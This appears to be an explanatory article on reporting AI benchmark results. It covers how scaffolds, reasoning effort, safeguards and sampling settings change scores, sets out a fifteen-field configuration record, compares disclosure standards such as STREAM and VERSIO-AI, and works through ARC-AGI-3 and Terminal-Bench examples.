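That split also depends on the order of the changes. If Sol's scaffold is changed before the model, the only measurement of the first step is OpenAI's, which found a gain of 25 points on the public set, not 37.2. Because the effects interact, the scaffold's share of the improvement depends on which model is used to measure it. The figures do support a very large gain from Sol to Astra under identical conditions. Constantin's headline, that the number came from the scaffold and not the model, goes too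 far, since Sol scored far below 99.9% with the settings OpenAI recommends.

Which model leads can also depend on the scaffold. In the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% in the Provider Adapter and 70.3% in the Standard scaffold, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard ranking with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

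ARC Prize's *Results* has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that does not name the scaffold, despite the promise to label each result. It lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, which must come from a different condition from its 81.2%, presumably the adapter. If so, Fable gains about 16 points from its adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra about 30 and Gemini 4 Argon about 48. The same column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, so readers of the official list can still make the comparison that Constantin warned against.

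### A shared scaffold or the provider's own

ARC Prize wants to measure a model's general intelligence, not the human ingenuity that went into a system built around it. In its view, a truly general system should cope with a new task without outside help, so a bare interface is a fair test. The Decoder reports a supporting experiment by ARC Prize and Duke University. With a hand-crafted scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

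That is good evidence against crediting a model with a scaffold designed for a particular game. It hardly applies to retained reasoning or compaction, because OpenAI offers both for any long conversation and neither contains knowledge of the games. Chollet's distinction between custom-made scaffolds and general settings reflects this difference.

Another advantage of a shared scaffold is that it doesn't change when a provider updates its software. It also doesn't favor companies with better engineers for everything around the model. A ranking from it shows how the models compare when each has to decide for itself what to write down.

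OpenAI replies that a generic interface is not neutral. The company trains and deploys its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so a scaffold that discards it puts them in a situation they were not trained for. A generic interface may also treat providers unequally. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. If it had, identical treatment would have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic.

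The choice of scaffold can also conflict with ARC Prize's aim of giving people and machines the same procedure. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, so restoring a model's earlier reasoning arguably brings its conditions closer to theirs, but giving it a code sandbox makes the conditions less alike.

The case for testing with a provider's settings is strongest when the reader intends to use the product. Someone who runs Astra in Codex gets retained reasoning and compaction, so a test for that person should include them. OpenAI also recommends such tests to people comparing models, but this is less convincing. Providers' adapters contain different software, so a small gap between two models may come from the quality of the compaction summaries. Testers can't inspect the hidden reasoning, so they can't check what the adapter carries forward. A provider could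 also raise the score by improving its compaction, without changing the model's weights.

Reporting both results, as ARC Prize now does, is best when the tester can afford it. The gap between them shows how much a model depends on its provider's memory features, which a single score can't show. If the gap is small, the model either keeps good notes by itself or gains little from those features. For Astra at the six settings, the second scaffold added $118,336 to a cost of $240,167, so a smaller evaluator might reasonably run both scaffolds at only one or two effort levels.

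### Scaffolds built for the test

Teams outside the big laboratories have changed much more than two API settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present Schema, a scaffold that makes the model write each game's mechanics as a program. Schema checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and once they match, the model uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set with Schema, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's official scaffold and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

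The gain is too large to be explained by one favorable choice, but the scaffold alone did not produce the figure. Sol first played every game at xhigh effort. The team then used max effort to rerun the games on which Sol had scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. Selecting attempts by the benchmark's own score could raise the result but not lower it. The 98.98% that Schema reports for Claude models is even harder to attribute to one system, because it combines results from Opus 4.8, which played first, and Fable 5, which replayed the weak games. ARC Prize has verified neither score.

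In August 2026, Nvidia researchers reportedly scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5 in a custom scaffold with a supervisor layer and managed memory, compared with 30% for the "raw" model. Both figures come from SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest with machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch story.

The 30% matches the official score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize measured that score on the semi-private games at high effort, the only setting it had time to test. The digest doesn't give the games, the effort setting or the number of attempts behind Nvidia's 100%. If Nvidia used the public games, as outside teams usually have to, the 70-point difference reflects a change of test as well as a change of scaffold.

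The 54.9-point gap between Sol and Astra in the Standard scaffold suggests that the model still matters a great deal. One of the summaries concludes that the scaffold, and no longer the model, determines how well agents do on long tasks, but a test of one model can't show that. Testing a much weaker model in the same scaffold would show how much the scaffold can make up for the model's weakness.

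Even builders can find their custom systems hard to describe. Karten's *Continual Harness* presents a scaffold that lets the model store memories, write reusable skills, call on subagents and revise its own prompt during play. The starting prompt alone would therefore not describe the system as it was an hour into the run. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, combines a file-based memory with pruned and compressed weights and several changes to the serving software. One of the submissions also switches to further-trained weights six hours after the start. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the performance, so the score can't be credited to the file-based memory alone.

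### When another model writes the scaffold

People wrote most of these scaffolds, but models can write them too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong "builder" models design scaffolds for a weaker "target" model whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, for example, working out where one character thinks another believes an object is.

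Each builder worked inside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex and received the instructions, sample code for calling the target and 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran the target on those questions, studied the mistakes and revised the scaffold, with no limit on the number of revisions. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the hidden questions. Qian and colleagues repeated each combination of builder, coding agent and target three times, for a total of 72 runs.

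The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91%, and every combination of builder and coding agent produced some gain. Having the target reason longer or answer more times contributed little. The improvement came mainly from using ordinary code for steps the target did unreliably, sending each type of question to its own procedure, and enforcing the answer format. On BigToM, one of the tests, the best scaffolds used fixed rules to get the answers. Most of the remaining errors involved deeply nested beliefs or inferring goals from actions, which are harder to turn into rules.

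Reporting this as "GPT-5.4-mini scores 91%" would be misleading. When a program works out the answer, the target's weights contribute little or nothing, and the builder that found the rule deserves the credit. The target's score also depends on the builder's settings, because builders at higher reasoning effort wrote better scaffolds. Qian and colleagues accept this and propose using the target's final score to measure the builder.

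Still, the target mattered on the other tests, where they argue that the scaffold made the reasoning easier without bypassing it. A tester could measure how much the target matters by running the finished scaffold with a still weaker target, or with random guesses in place of the target's replies. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold is producing most of it. Logging how many questions the code settled without the target would take less effort. Neither check would show whether the scaffold works beyond these four tests, and the Duke result gives reason to doubt that it does.

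This doesn't matter to a company that wants cheap, accurate answers to one type of question, because it can buy the whole system and doesn't care which part is responsible for the results. But it is a problem for ranking models, and it complicates finding out what the weights can do at their best, since a scaffold can contain knowledge that the weights lack. Astra's programs in PRO-LONG are easier to attribute. Astra wrote them itself during the run, from what it had observed in the game, so they are evidence of its own ability to use a sandbox.

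### Describing the scaffold

Others can recreate the conditions of a test from the exact version of the scaffold's code, if it is public, but not from a name such as "official harness" or "Codex". ARC Prize publishes its benchmarking code and model configurations, along with replays of the games. When the code can't be public, testers should at least describe what the model received with each request and what happened to its earlier reasoning.

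The description should state the rule for shortening the history with both a number and a unit. OpenAI's change from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens made little difference on grids of single digits. In ordinary English, the same change would have let the model keep far more of its history, because a token covers several characters. If the scaffold uses compaction, the description should also say what writes the summary, because a stronger model in that role could help a weaker one, as Qian and colleagues' builders did.

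A scaffold's tools and limits are easy to list, but it is also easy to forget to mention the ones it lacks. Unless the description says "no code execution, no web search", readers can't tell whether the system had them. The description should also say how invalid replies were handled, which limits could end a run, and how many runs reached them.

Finally, the description should include who or what built the scaffold and what they had seen of the test. A general-purpose interface that predates the benchmark, a scaffold tuned on the public games and one written from 195 answered questions can all produce a score above 90%. Those scores support very different conclusions about how the same model would do on a task nobody had prepared it for.

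## Writing the configuration record

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon on two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model. The scores, one from a paper and one from a blog post, were about ten points apart. One came from a run with the official scaffold, whose version label had since moved, and the other from a run with a custom scaffold. After reading both reports and the benchmark's code repository, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

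A configuration record is a list of the tester's choices, published with the score. If two results each had one, readers could see within minutes whether the results were comparable.

### Fifteen fields

Each field prevents at least one false reading of the score.

| Field | What to write down | False reading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and date | The provider's exact identifier and the first and last day of testing | An alias still points to the weights tested |
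| Access route and tier | App, API or downloaded weights, with the host and product tier | A result from ChatGPT describes a single model in the API |
| Safeguards and fallback | Which safeguards were on, how many tasks they stopped, and which model took over | One model wrote every answer, or a blocked question was too hard for it |
| Effort | The setting, and whether it was the default that day | "High" is the maximum, or means the same at two companies |
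| Token and time limits | Every ceiling, and how many runs reached it | A cut-off answer was a wrong answer |
| Sampling parameters | Temperature, top-p, use of seeds, serving software | Many samples are many different tries |
| Attempts and selection | Answers generated, answers submitted, and the rule or selector between them | One attempt would do as well as a vote |
| Scaffold and prompts | Version or commit, full prompts, rule for shortening the history | The weights alone earned the score |
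| Tools and internet access | What the model could use and what the tester blocked | The model worked out an answer that it looked up |
| Tuning for the test | Any fine-tuning, and each round of changes to prompts | The ordinary model would do as well on a new task |
| Benchmark version | Release, subset and its size, answer format | Two scores under one benchmark name come from the same test |
| Grader | Version of the code, or the grading model and its prompt | A change in grading was a change in ability |
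| Exclusions and failures | Dropped tasks with reasons, and failures counted by type | The percentage covers the whole test |
| Cost | Total tokens and dollars, with the date of the prices | Two systems with equal scores are equally practical |
| Uncertainty | Number of complete runs, the interval, and what it covers | A small gap between two models is a real one |

Some of these fields need more precision than their names suggest. For example, an agent test runs in a software environment that testers often distribute as a container image, a packaged copy of an operating system and its programs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want testers to report the image's digest, a code calculated from its contents, because whoever controls a tag such as "latest" can move it to a different image. None of the eight agent-benchmark papers they audited gave a digest.

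Sampling parameters also need more than a phrase to describe. Temperature controls how random each choice of token is, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. A paper may report only "greedy decoding", which means always choosing the most likely token. Moghadasi and Ghaderi count that as partial disclosure because it omits the serving software, the token limit and the rule for combining runs. Programs that serve open-weight models handle stop signals and batches differently, so the same weights can take different steps in a long task.

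Seeds belong in this field too. When Chen and colleagues removed a fixed seed from one set of disaster-planning runs, the average number of distinct responses per task rose from 2.03 to 3.96. The number of tasks with at least one correct plan rose from 133 to 139, which could be due to chance.

The answer format matters as much as the benchmark's release number. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which on its own would suggest that o3 was no improvement. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's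 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI's early version also had slightly different questions.

Testers often run a subset of a benchmark to save money. Running an agent on all 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench costs thousands of dollars per model. The record should give the number of tasks and how the tester chose them, because 100 random tasks and the 100 easiest tasks support different conclusions.

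A model used as a grader needs a short record of its own. *LLJ Cards* (2026) asks for the grading model's version, the final prompts, the cost, and the steps that turn its output into a score. It criticises descriptions such as "ChatGPT" as too vague. The record should also include how often the grader agreed with people on a sample of answers.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends documenting what the tester changed in every round of tuning, why, and how the results changed. Without that history, readers cannot tell whether a prompt scored well because it fixed a misunderstanding or because it was the best of forty tried on the same questions.

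### What the existing standards require

STREAM is the most detailed standard for dangerous-capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote its 28 criteria for reports of chemical and biological benchmarks, with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the rest. Three criteria cover elicitation:

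| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were complete or reduced | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how their ability differs from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether evaluators tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't; how far refusals affected the test |
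| Elicitation methods | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning, each briefly | Fine-tuning data, how they designed the prompts, token and time ceilings, sampling parameters such as temperature |

STREAM requires a report to state the token limit only for full credit, which is questionable because a tight limit can leave a capable model with no answer. None of the three criteria names the reasoning-effort setting, so a developer could describe its methods at length and still leave out the setting. STREAM is much stronger on safeguards and grading. It also requires all the information in one document, so a developer can't rely on details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

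VERSIO-AI, the checklist by Gringras and Salahshoor, is for academic papers that test a named model on an applied task. Its 13 items are:

1. the exact model identifier
2. the provider and access method
3. the evaluation dates
4. the tier within the model family, and why the researchers chose it
5. the "capability frame", meaning whether the paper claims to describe the frontier, a deployed product or one tier
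6. the comparators and their versions
7. whether reasoning was on
8. the reasoning effort or budget
9. tools and retrieval
10. the scaffold
11. the prompting strategy
12. sampling parameters and the number of runs
13. whether the conclusions match the evidence

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7. They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. Item 5 is unusual because it covers the paper's claim as well as the settings. A paper that tests GPT-5.4-mini and presents the result as the frontier of AI would fail it.

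The separate specification and its template for journals base rejection on items 1 and 3 instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules. Combining the rules would be sensible, since a date adds only a few words and a later reader may be unable to recover it. VERSIO-AI has no separate item for safeguards, token limits, the grader or cost.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, object to creating another form because, they argue, evaluators have rarely adopted such forms. Their software instead gathers published information about models, benchmarks and runs into one record. The software's reproducibility check draws mainly on five settings: temperature, top-p, maximum tokens, prompt template and reasoning.

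The software also makes vague claims more specific. For example, it restates GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, reported by Artificial Analysis. But none of the five settings identifies the scaffold, the safeguards or the number of attempts, and software can't collect settings that were never published.

Chen and colleagues' checklist for test-time inference is narrower, with six factors: the prompt and scaffold, the sampling controls, the processing of outputs, what the serving software did, the total resources, and the selector. In their own runs, a clean-up step applied to the outputs raised the number of tasks for which tree search had a correct plan from 145 to 153, but left ordinary sampling at 139. Applying it to only one method would have distorted the comparison. The serving software matters because when one search program requested several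 samples at a time, one backend returned them all, while the other returned only one per request.

All four standards cover prompting and sampling in some form, but they differ most on safeguards and resources. A paper could answer all 13 VERSIO-AI items about Claude Fable 5 without revealing that another model had answered two-fifths of the questions. STREAM's safeguard criterion is designed to bring this out. Only Chen and colleagues' checklist requires counting the tokens spent on discarded candidates. It has no factor for the model's version because it is designed for comparing methods on a known model.

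The standards also have different users. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade OpenAI's o3 report, Anthropic's Claude 4 report and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report, all written before STREAM existed, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. None of the three reports gave full elicitation details.

VERSIO-AI is a proposal, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect to revise items 5 and 12 after a comment period. Evaluation Cards is a public website with results from 30 organisations. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind it, lets readers report wrong numbers and keeps a version history of corrections. Chen and colleagues' checklist is for researchers who compare search or voting methods.

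Governments have published broader guides. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The international network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. It adds that graders and scoring criteria should be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A record that lists these two groups separately makes it easy to check whether a tester followed this rule.

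### A record for one published run

Chen and colleagues disclose enough to fill in most of a record. The one below covers their first set of ordinary samples from Qwen3.5-9B. Its entries come from the paper's main text, and "unknown" marks anything missing there. The paper gives its decoding settings and serving details in an appendix.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and date | Qwen3.5-9B. Unknown: revision of the weights, dates of the run |
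| Access route and tier | Open weights, probably on the university computing clusters that the acknowledgements list. Serving software: see appendix |
| Safeguards and fallback | None mentioned |
| Effort | Unknown: whether reasoning was on |
| Token and time limits | Unknown |
| Sampling parameters | See appendix |
| Attempts and selection | 34 plans per task, generated independently; one submitted, by plurality vote with a fixed tie-break |
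| Scaffold and prompts | A step-by-step reasoning prompt with worked examples and a list of 26 tools. Code is public. Unknown: commit |
| Tools and internet access | The model planned tool calls but did not run them. No internet access mentioned |
| Tuning for the test | 50 separate tasks for development. No fine-tuning mentioned |
| Benchmark version | DisasterBench, 183 of 233 tasks, after setting aside the first 50. Unknown: release |
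| Grader | Code that requires an exact match with an expert-checked plan |
| Exclusions and failures | No excluded tasks mentioned. Of the 54 failures, 24 had no correct plan, 28 lost the vote and 2 lost a tie |
| Cost | 263,000 tokens per task, about 48 million in all. Unknown: dollars or computing time |
| Uncertainty | 129 of 183 correct (70.5%); 128 in a second run. No interval in the main text for this score |

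The biggest omission is the reasoning setting. On a benchmark of structured arguments, *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B fully solved 17.8% of tasks with reasoning off and 26.1% with it on. Token counts suggest that Chen and colleagues ran Qwen with reasoning off. It used about 7,700 tokens per plan, while GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning mode, used about 7,400 on the same tasks. Long reasoning would probably have produced a much larger difference, but readers shouldn't have to infer the setting from token counts.

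The close agreement between the two runs could also mislead, because both used the same 183 tasks. If those were a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% interval for the first score would run from about 64% to 77%. The missing commit is less serious because anyone can read the published code, though they would have to assume it hasn't changed since the run.

### Objections to publishing all this

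Companies may not want competitors to see a scaffold or the data they used for fine-tuning. That is a reason to withhold those fields, but not the effort setting, token limit or number of attempts, from which a competitor learns little. McCaslin and colleagues changed or dropped criteria that their reviewers considered sensitive.

A company that keeps its scaffold secret could still publish a digest of the code. The digest would not reveal the code, but an auditor who later received the code could check that it was the same version. The public still could not judge how much of the score was due to the scaffold, so a secret scaffold weakens any claim about the model itself.

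Disclosure is more dangerous when the test concerns weapons or cyberattacks, because a full account of how testers got past the safeguards would show others how to do it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to withhold such methods from the public, along with hazardous test questions and questions that could leak into training data.

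One of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples gives the number of jailbreaking techniques (47) and the hours spent developing the methods (240) without describing the techniques. Those numbers are safe to publish and let readers see whether the attempt was serious, though not whether it was any good.

STREAM's criterion that evaluators report results under different conditions, such as with and without tools, is harder to reconcile with this. Such reporting helps readers understand a score, but in a weapons test it could show an attacker which tool is worth obtaining. In that case, the evaluator could publish the range of scores and give the breakdown only to a trusted body.

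Repeated runs are expensive, and some evaluators can afford only one. They can still complete the record, because "one run" is a valid entry. Evaluators can also concentrate repeats where they help most. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists five repeats for a set of 40 physics problems and one for a set of 3,000 questions. The international network accepts that evaluators must trade thoroughness against cost, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

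Writing the record takes far less work than running the test. Artificial Analysis lists the benchmark versions, question counts, repeats and scoring rules on one methodology page with a version history, so it doesn't have to restate them for every model. Test software already logs many of the remaining fields, and Ghosh and colleagues use converters that read logs from Inspect and other evaluation programs.

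The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and then nobody can repeat the test, even with a perfect record. The record still identifies what was tested, so readers can avoid applying an old result to a new service. If testers also save every output, others can regrade the answers and find a faulty grader or a miscounted refusal. But learning how the model would have done with a higher token limit requires a new run, which is possible only if the provider keeps old snapshots available to auditors.

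### What an auditor can see

ISED recommends disclosure in layers for three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the system's developer. The public version can contain nearly all of the fifteen fields. An auditor or regulator can receive the jailbreak prompts, the scaffold's code, the hazardous questions and the complete transcripts, whether or not a law requires it. The developer needs details of any weakness it has to fix.

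Under STREAM, a developer that leaves out a sensitive detail can still get credit if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report. The statement is more useful if it describes what the independent party did. Reading a description of the elicitation is a weak check, examining the transcripts is better, and rerunning part of the test is better still. ISED also proposes that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. This matters because readers have to trust the independent party about whatever they can't see.

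### A short form for headlines

No headline has room for fifteen fields. A workable short form is **model (snapshot, effort, scaffold, attempts)**, followed by the score and the exact test. GPT-6 Astra's two results would then look like this, with the provider's identifier in place of "snapshot":

- GPT-6 Astra (snapshot, max effort, Standard scaffold, one run): 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set
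- GPT-6 Astra (snapshot, high effort, Provider Adapter, one run): 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set

A writer who doesn't know one of the four should write "not stated", because readers tend to assume a missing setting was an ordinary one. The effort setting takes hardly any space in a table. Deveci and colleagues fit 42 configurations of 18 models into a single column, with entries such as "low 12.4 / med. 21.5 / high 29.0" for GPT-OSS 120B.

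The short form still leaves out the safeguards, which can be a serious omission. Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond would have the same label, even though they were 38 points apart because Vals AI treated refusals differently. If safeguards stopped more than a few tasks, the label needs a fifth entry, such as "fallback on 8% of tasks". The short form also omits the token limit, tools, tuning, grader, cost and uncertainty. A link to the full record can supply these, if the publisher dates each version and keeps the old ones.

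## Judging a score that someone else reported

Most published scores come without a full configuration record. For example, a Forkast news report gave xAI's Grok 4.6 a score of "26% on Terminal-Bench", while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 88.4% for the same model on Terminal-Bench v2.1. Both figures can be correct, and finding out why they differ takes only a few minutes.

### Five steps

1. Trace the number to the table it came from, and read the footnotes and the benchmark's own page.
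2. List the missing fields, using the fifteen in the configuration record as a prompt.
3. Work out which way each gap could have pushed the score, and how far if there are figures to go on.
4. Look for a run by somebody else, and check that it isn't the same number quoted again.
5. Write down the strongest conclusion that holds however the gaps are filled.

Step 3 takes the most thought. These are the usual directions:

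| Missing detail | What could have raised the score | What could have lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | A top setting that few users choose | A low or default setting |
| Limits | Unusually generous ceilings | A ceiling that cut off answers |
| Attempts | A vote, or the best of several tries | A single unlucky run |
| Scaffold | Software tuned on the same benchmark | An interface that drops earlier reasoning |
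| Refusals | Leaving refused tasks out of the average | Counting them as failures |
| Benchmark version | Easier tasks | Harder or faulty tasks |

The last row can matter a lot. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that missing results don't affect a ranking. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes an internal test of 29 engineering tasks on which Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%. According to a footnote, Sol's score excludes two tasks it refused. If all tasks count equally, giving Sol zero for both would lower its score to 48.5%, and giving it full marks would raise it to 55.4%. Grok leads either way, so the refusals can't explain its lead. The conclusion still has to name the settings, because Sol ran at xhigh, one step below its maximum.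 Nobody outside xAI can rerun the test.

### Working through Grok 4.6's launch table

Forkast's figures match the results table in xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). The table labels the row "Terminal-Bench v3.0" and the columns Grok 4.6 High, Grok 4.5 High, GPT-5.6 Sol Max and Fable 5 Max. The news report omitted the benchmark version and the effort settings.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 are different tests, and the 74 tasks in version 3.0 are harder. Terminal-Bench reports that Fable 5 passes 83.8% of version 2.1 and 33.8% of version 3.0, while Grok 4.5 falls from 79.3% to 17.8%. The order of the models also changes. Grok 4.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but about three points behind it on version 3.0.

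Even "3.0" doesn't fully specify the task set. Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (2026) describes the release as an alpha whose tasks will continue to change. Version 4.0 then removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and set a flat eight-hour time limit. Terminal-Bench now raises the first digit whenever a change requires testers to rerun the models, so scores with different first digits aren't comparable.

xAI's model card fills several more gaps. Harbor ran the Terminal-Bench evaluations, and Grok 4.6 worked in xAI's own scaffold, Grok Build. Fable 5's label is "max, with fallback", which the launch post shortens to "Max". The card also has a result for Claude Opus 5, which scored 43.5% and beat all the models in the launch table. The launch post leaves Opus 5 out, although it was ahead of Grok 4.6 at high effort on at least eight of the ten tests listed there.

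The difference in effort settings puts Grok at a disadvantage. AWS's *Grok 4.6* lists four effort levels for the model: low, medium, high and xhigh. Grok therefore ran one step below its top setting, while its rivals ran at theirs. xAI published scores at both settings for four tests, which give some idea of how much difference the extra step makes.

| Test | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh | Fable 5, max with fallback | GPT-5.6 Sol, max |
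|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 67.2% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.9% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| EEBench | 53.0% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 39.4% |
| CADBench | 87.8% | 88.4% | – | 86.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26.0% | – | 34.1% | 34.6% |

On CursorBench and EEBench, Grok's top reasoning setting, xhigh, moves it from behind Fable 5 to ahead of it. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok would need to gain more than eight points to catch either rival, and its largest gain in the table is seven. Kryukov and colleagues found that xhigh adds only about 25% more reasoning per step, so it would probably narrow the gap without closing it. xAI gives no xhigh score for Terminal-Bench 3.0, so this is a guess based on other tests.

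The effect of the scaffold is harder to judge. Terminal-Bench ran Grok 4.5 in Cursor's command-line agent and got 17.8%, whereas xAI's card gives 15.7%. The difference is equivalent to fewer than two of the 74 tasks, so it could be due to the scaffold, a change in the tasks or chance. Grok 4.6 trails Sol by the equivalent of about six tasks, and the card gives no confidence interval for that gap.

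For rival models, xAI used the "best of self-reported or publicly available results". This favours the rivals, so Grok's wins in the table are more convincing than its losses. But a generous rule for each score doesn't make up for omitting the strongest competitor. There may also be a copying error. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, the launch post lists 63.6% for Fable 5, while the card lists 64.9% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5.

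Step 4 is easy to get wrong here. The launch table's 61 on the Intelligence Index is Artificial Analysis's own figure, so its exact match with Artificial Analysis doesn't confirm it. Kryukov and colleagues' Rails tests are separate evidence. With both models at their top settings, Sol solved more runs than Grok 4.6. Sol also came out ahead on Terminal-Bench, but the difference in the Rails tests could be chance.

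The table still shows that Grok 4.6, run in Grok Build at its second-highest effort, did worse on Terminal-Bench 3.0 in August 2026 than Sol and Fable 5 did at max. It also supports a real improvement over Grok 4.5, which scored 15.7%. The comparison may understate that improvement, because both Grok models ran at "high", which was the maximum for 4.5 but not for 4.6. It would be wrong to conclude that Grok 4.6 is bad at command-line work in general, since it scored 88.4% on the older test.

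### What one row of a leaderboard stands for

Independent testers run many models under documented conditions, so they are a good source of second measurements. But they differ in what they count as one entry.

| Source | One row is | Where the effort setting appears |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A model at one setting | Usually in the row's name |
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | A model name and release date | In the underlying data; the index pools settings |
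| Vals AI | A model, sometimes split by whether reasoning is on | On the model's own page |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A model in one scaffold | No column for it |

Artificial Analysis uses labels such as "DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Reasoning, Max Effort)". It also plots every effort variant of a release against its cost. The labels aren't always complete, however. Its post about Grok 4.6 marks Sol as "max" and Fable 5 as "max with fallback" but gives no setting for Grok. Readers have to check xAI's table to find that Grok's score is for the "High" setting.

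The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 59 benchmarks into one number per model. To capture the upper end of each model's ability, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* takes the highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosts, provided the model's name and release date are the same. A model's index value can therefore combine a mathematics score from one setting with a coding score from another, even if no single configuration produced both. The index suits someone who wants to know what the weights can do, but not someone choosing which setting to pay for. The underlying data records the settings in identifiers such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07_high".

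Vals AI's home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, has a chart of the best model from each company, mostly identified by name alone. In October 2026 the chart showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 for Anthropic, with 67.04%, and left out Opus 5.5, which had 66.97%. The settings are on separate pages, such as Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking)* (2025), which lists high effort, a temperature of 1 and a maximum output of 64,000 tokens. Vals AI ranked that model separately from the version with reasoning off.

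Grok 4.6 would appear on EEBench twice, at 53.0% and 60.0%, if the list had one row per configuration, but only at 60.0% if it had one row per model. Readers can shorten the per-configuration list themselves by keeping each model's best row, but they can't recover the dropped rows from the shorter list without the original data. A drawback of the longer list is that a model with five effort settings gets five chances to come first by luck.

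Scores also vary with the scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 ranks first with 83.4% in Codex and fifth with 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold. The model column alone doesn't distinguish the two entries.

An independent run can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but can't tell which one was responsible because benchmark reports often omit the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI documents its own tests much more fully. For FrontierMath, it publishes the whole prompt, including the hard limit of a million tokens and the requirement to answer after 660,000.

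### What academic papers leave out

Gaps like these are the norm in academic research. To measure them, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidate records. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort to screen the titles and abstracts, and identified 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task. The full text was available for about a quarter of these.

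| What the paper disclosed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% (23 of 1,044) |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| The date of the evaluation, in the full text | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Every setting they checked that applied, in the full text | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

The two rows about reasoning cover only papers on models with a reasoning mode.

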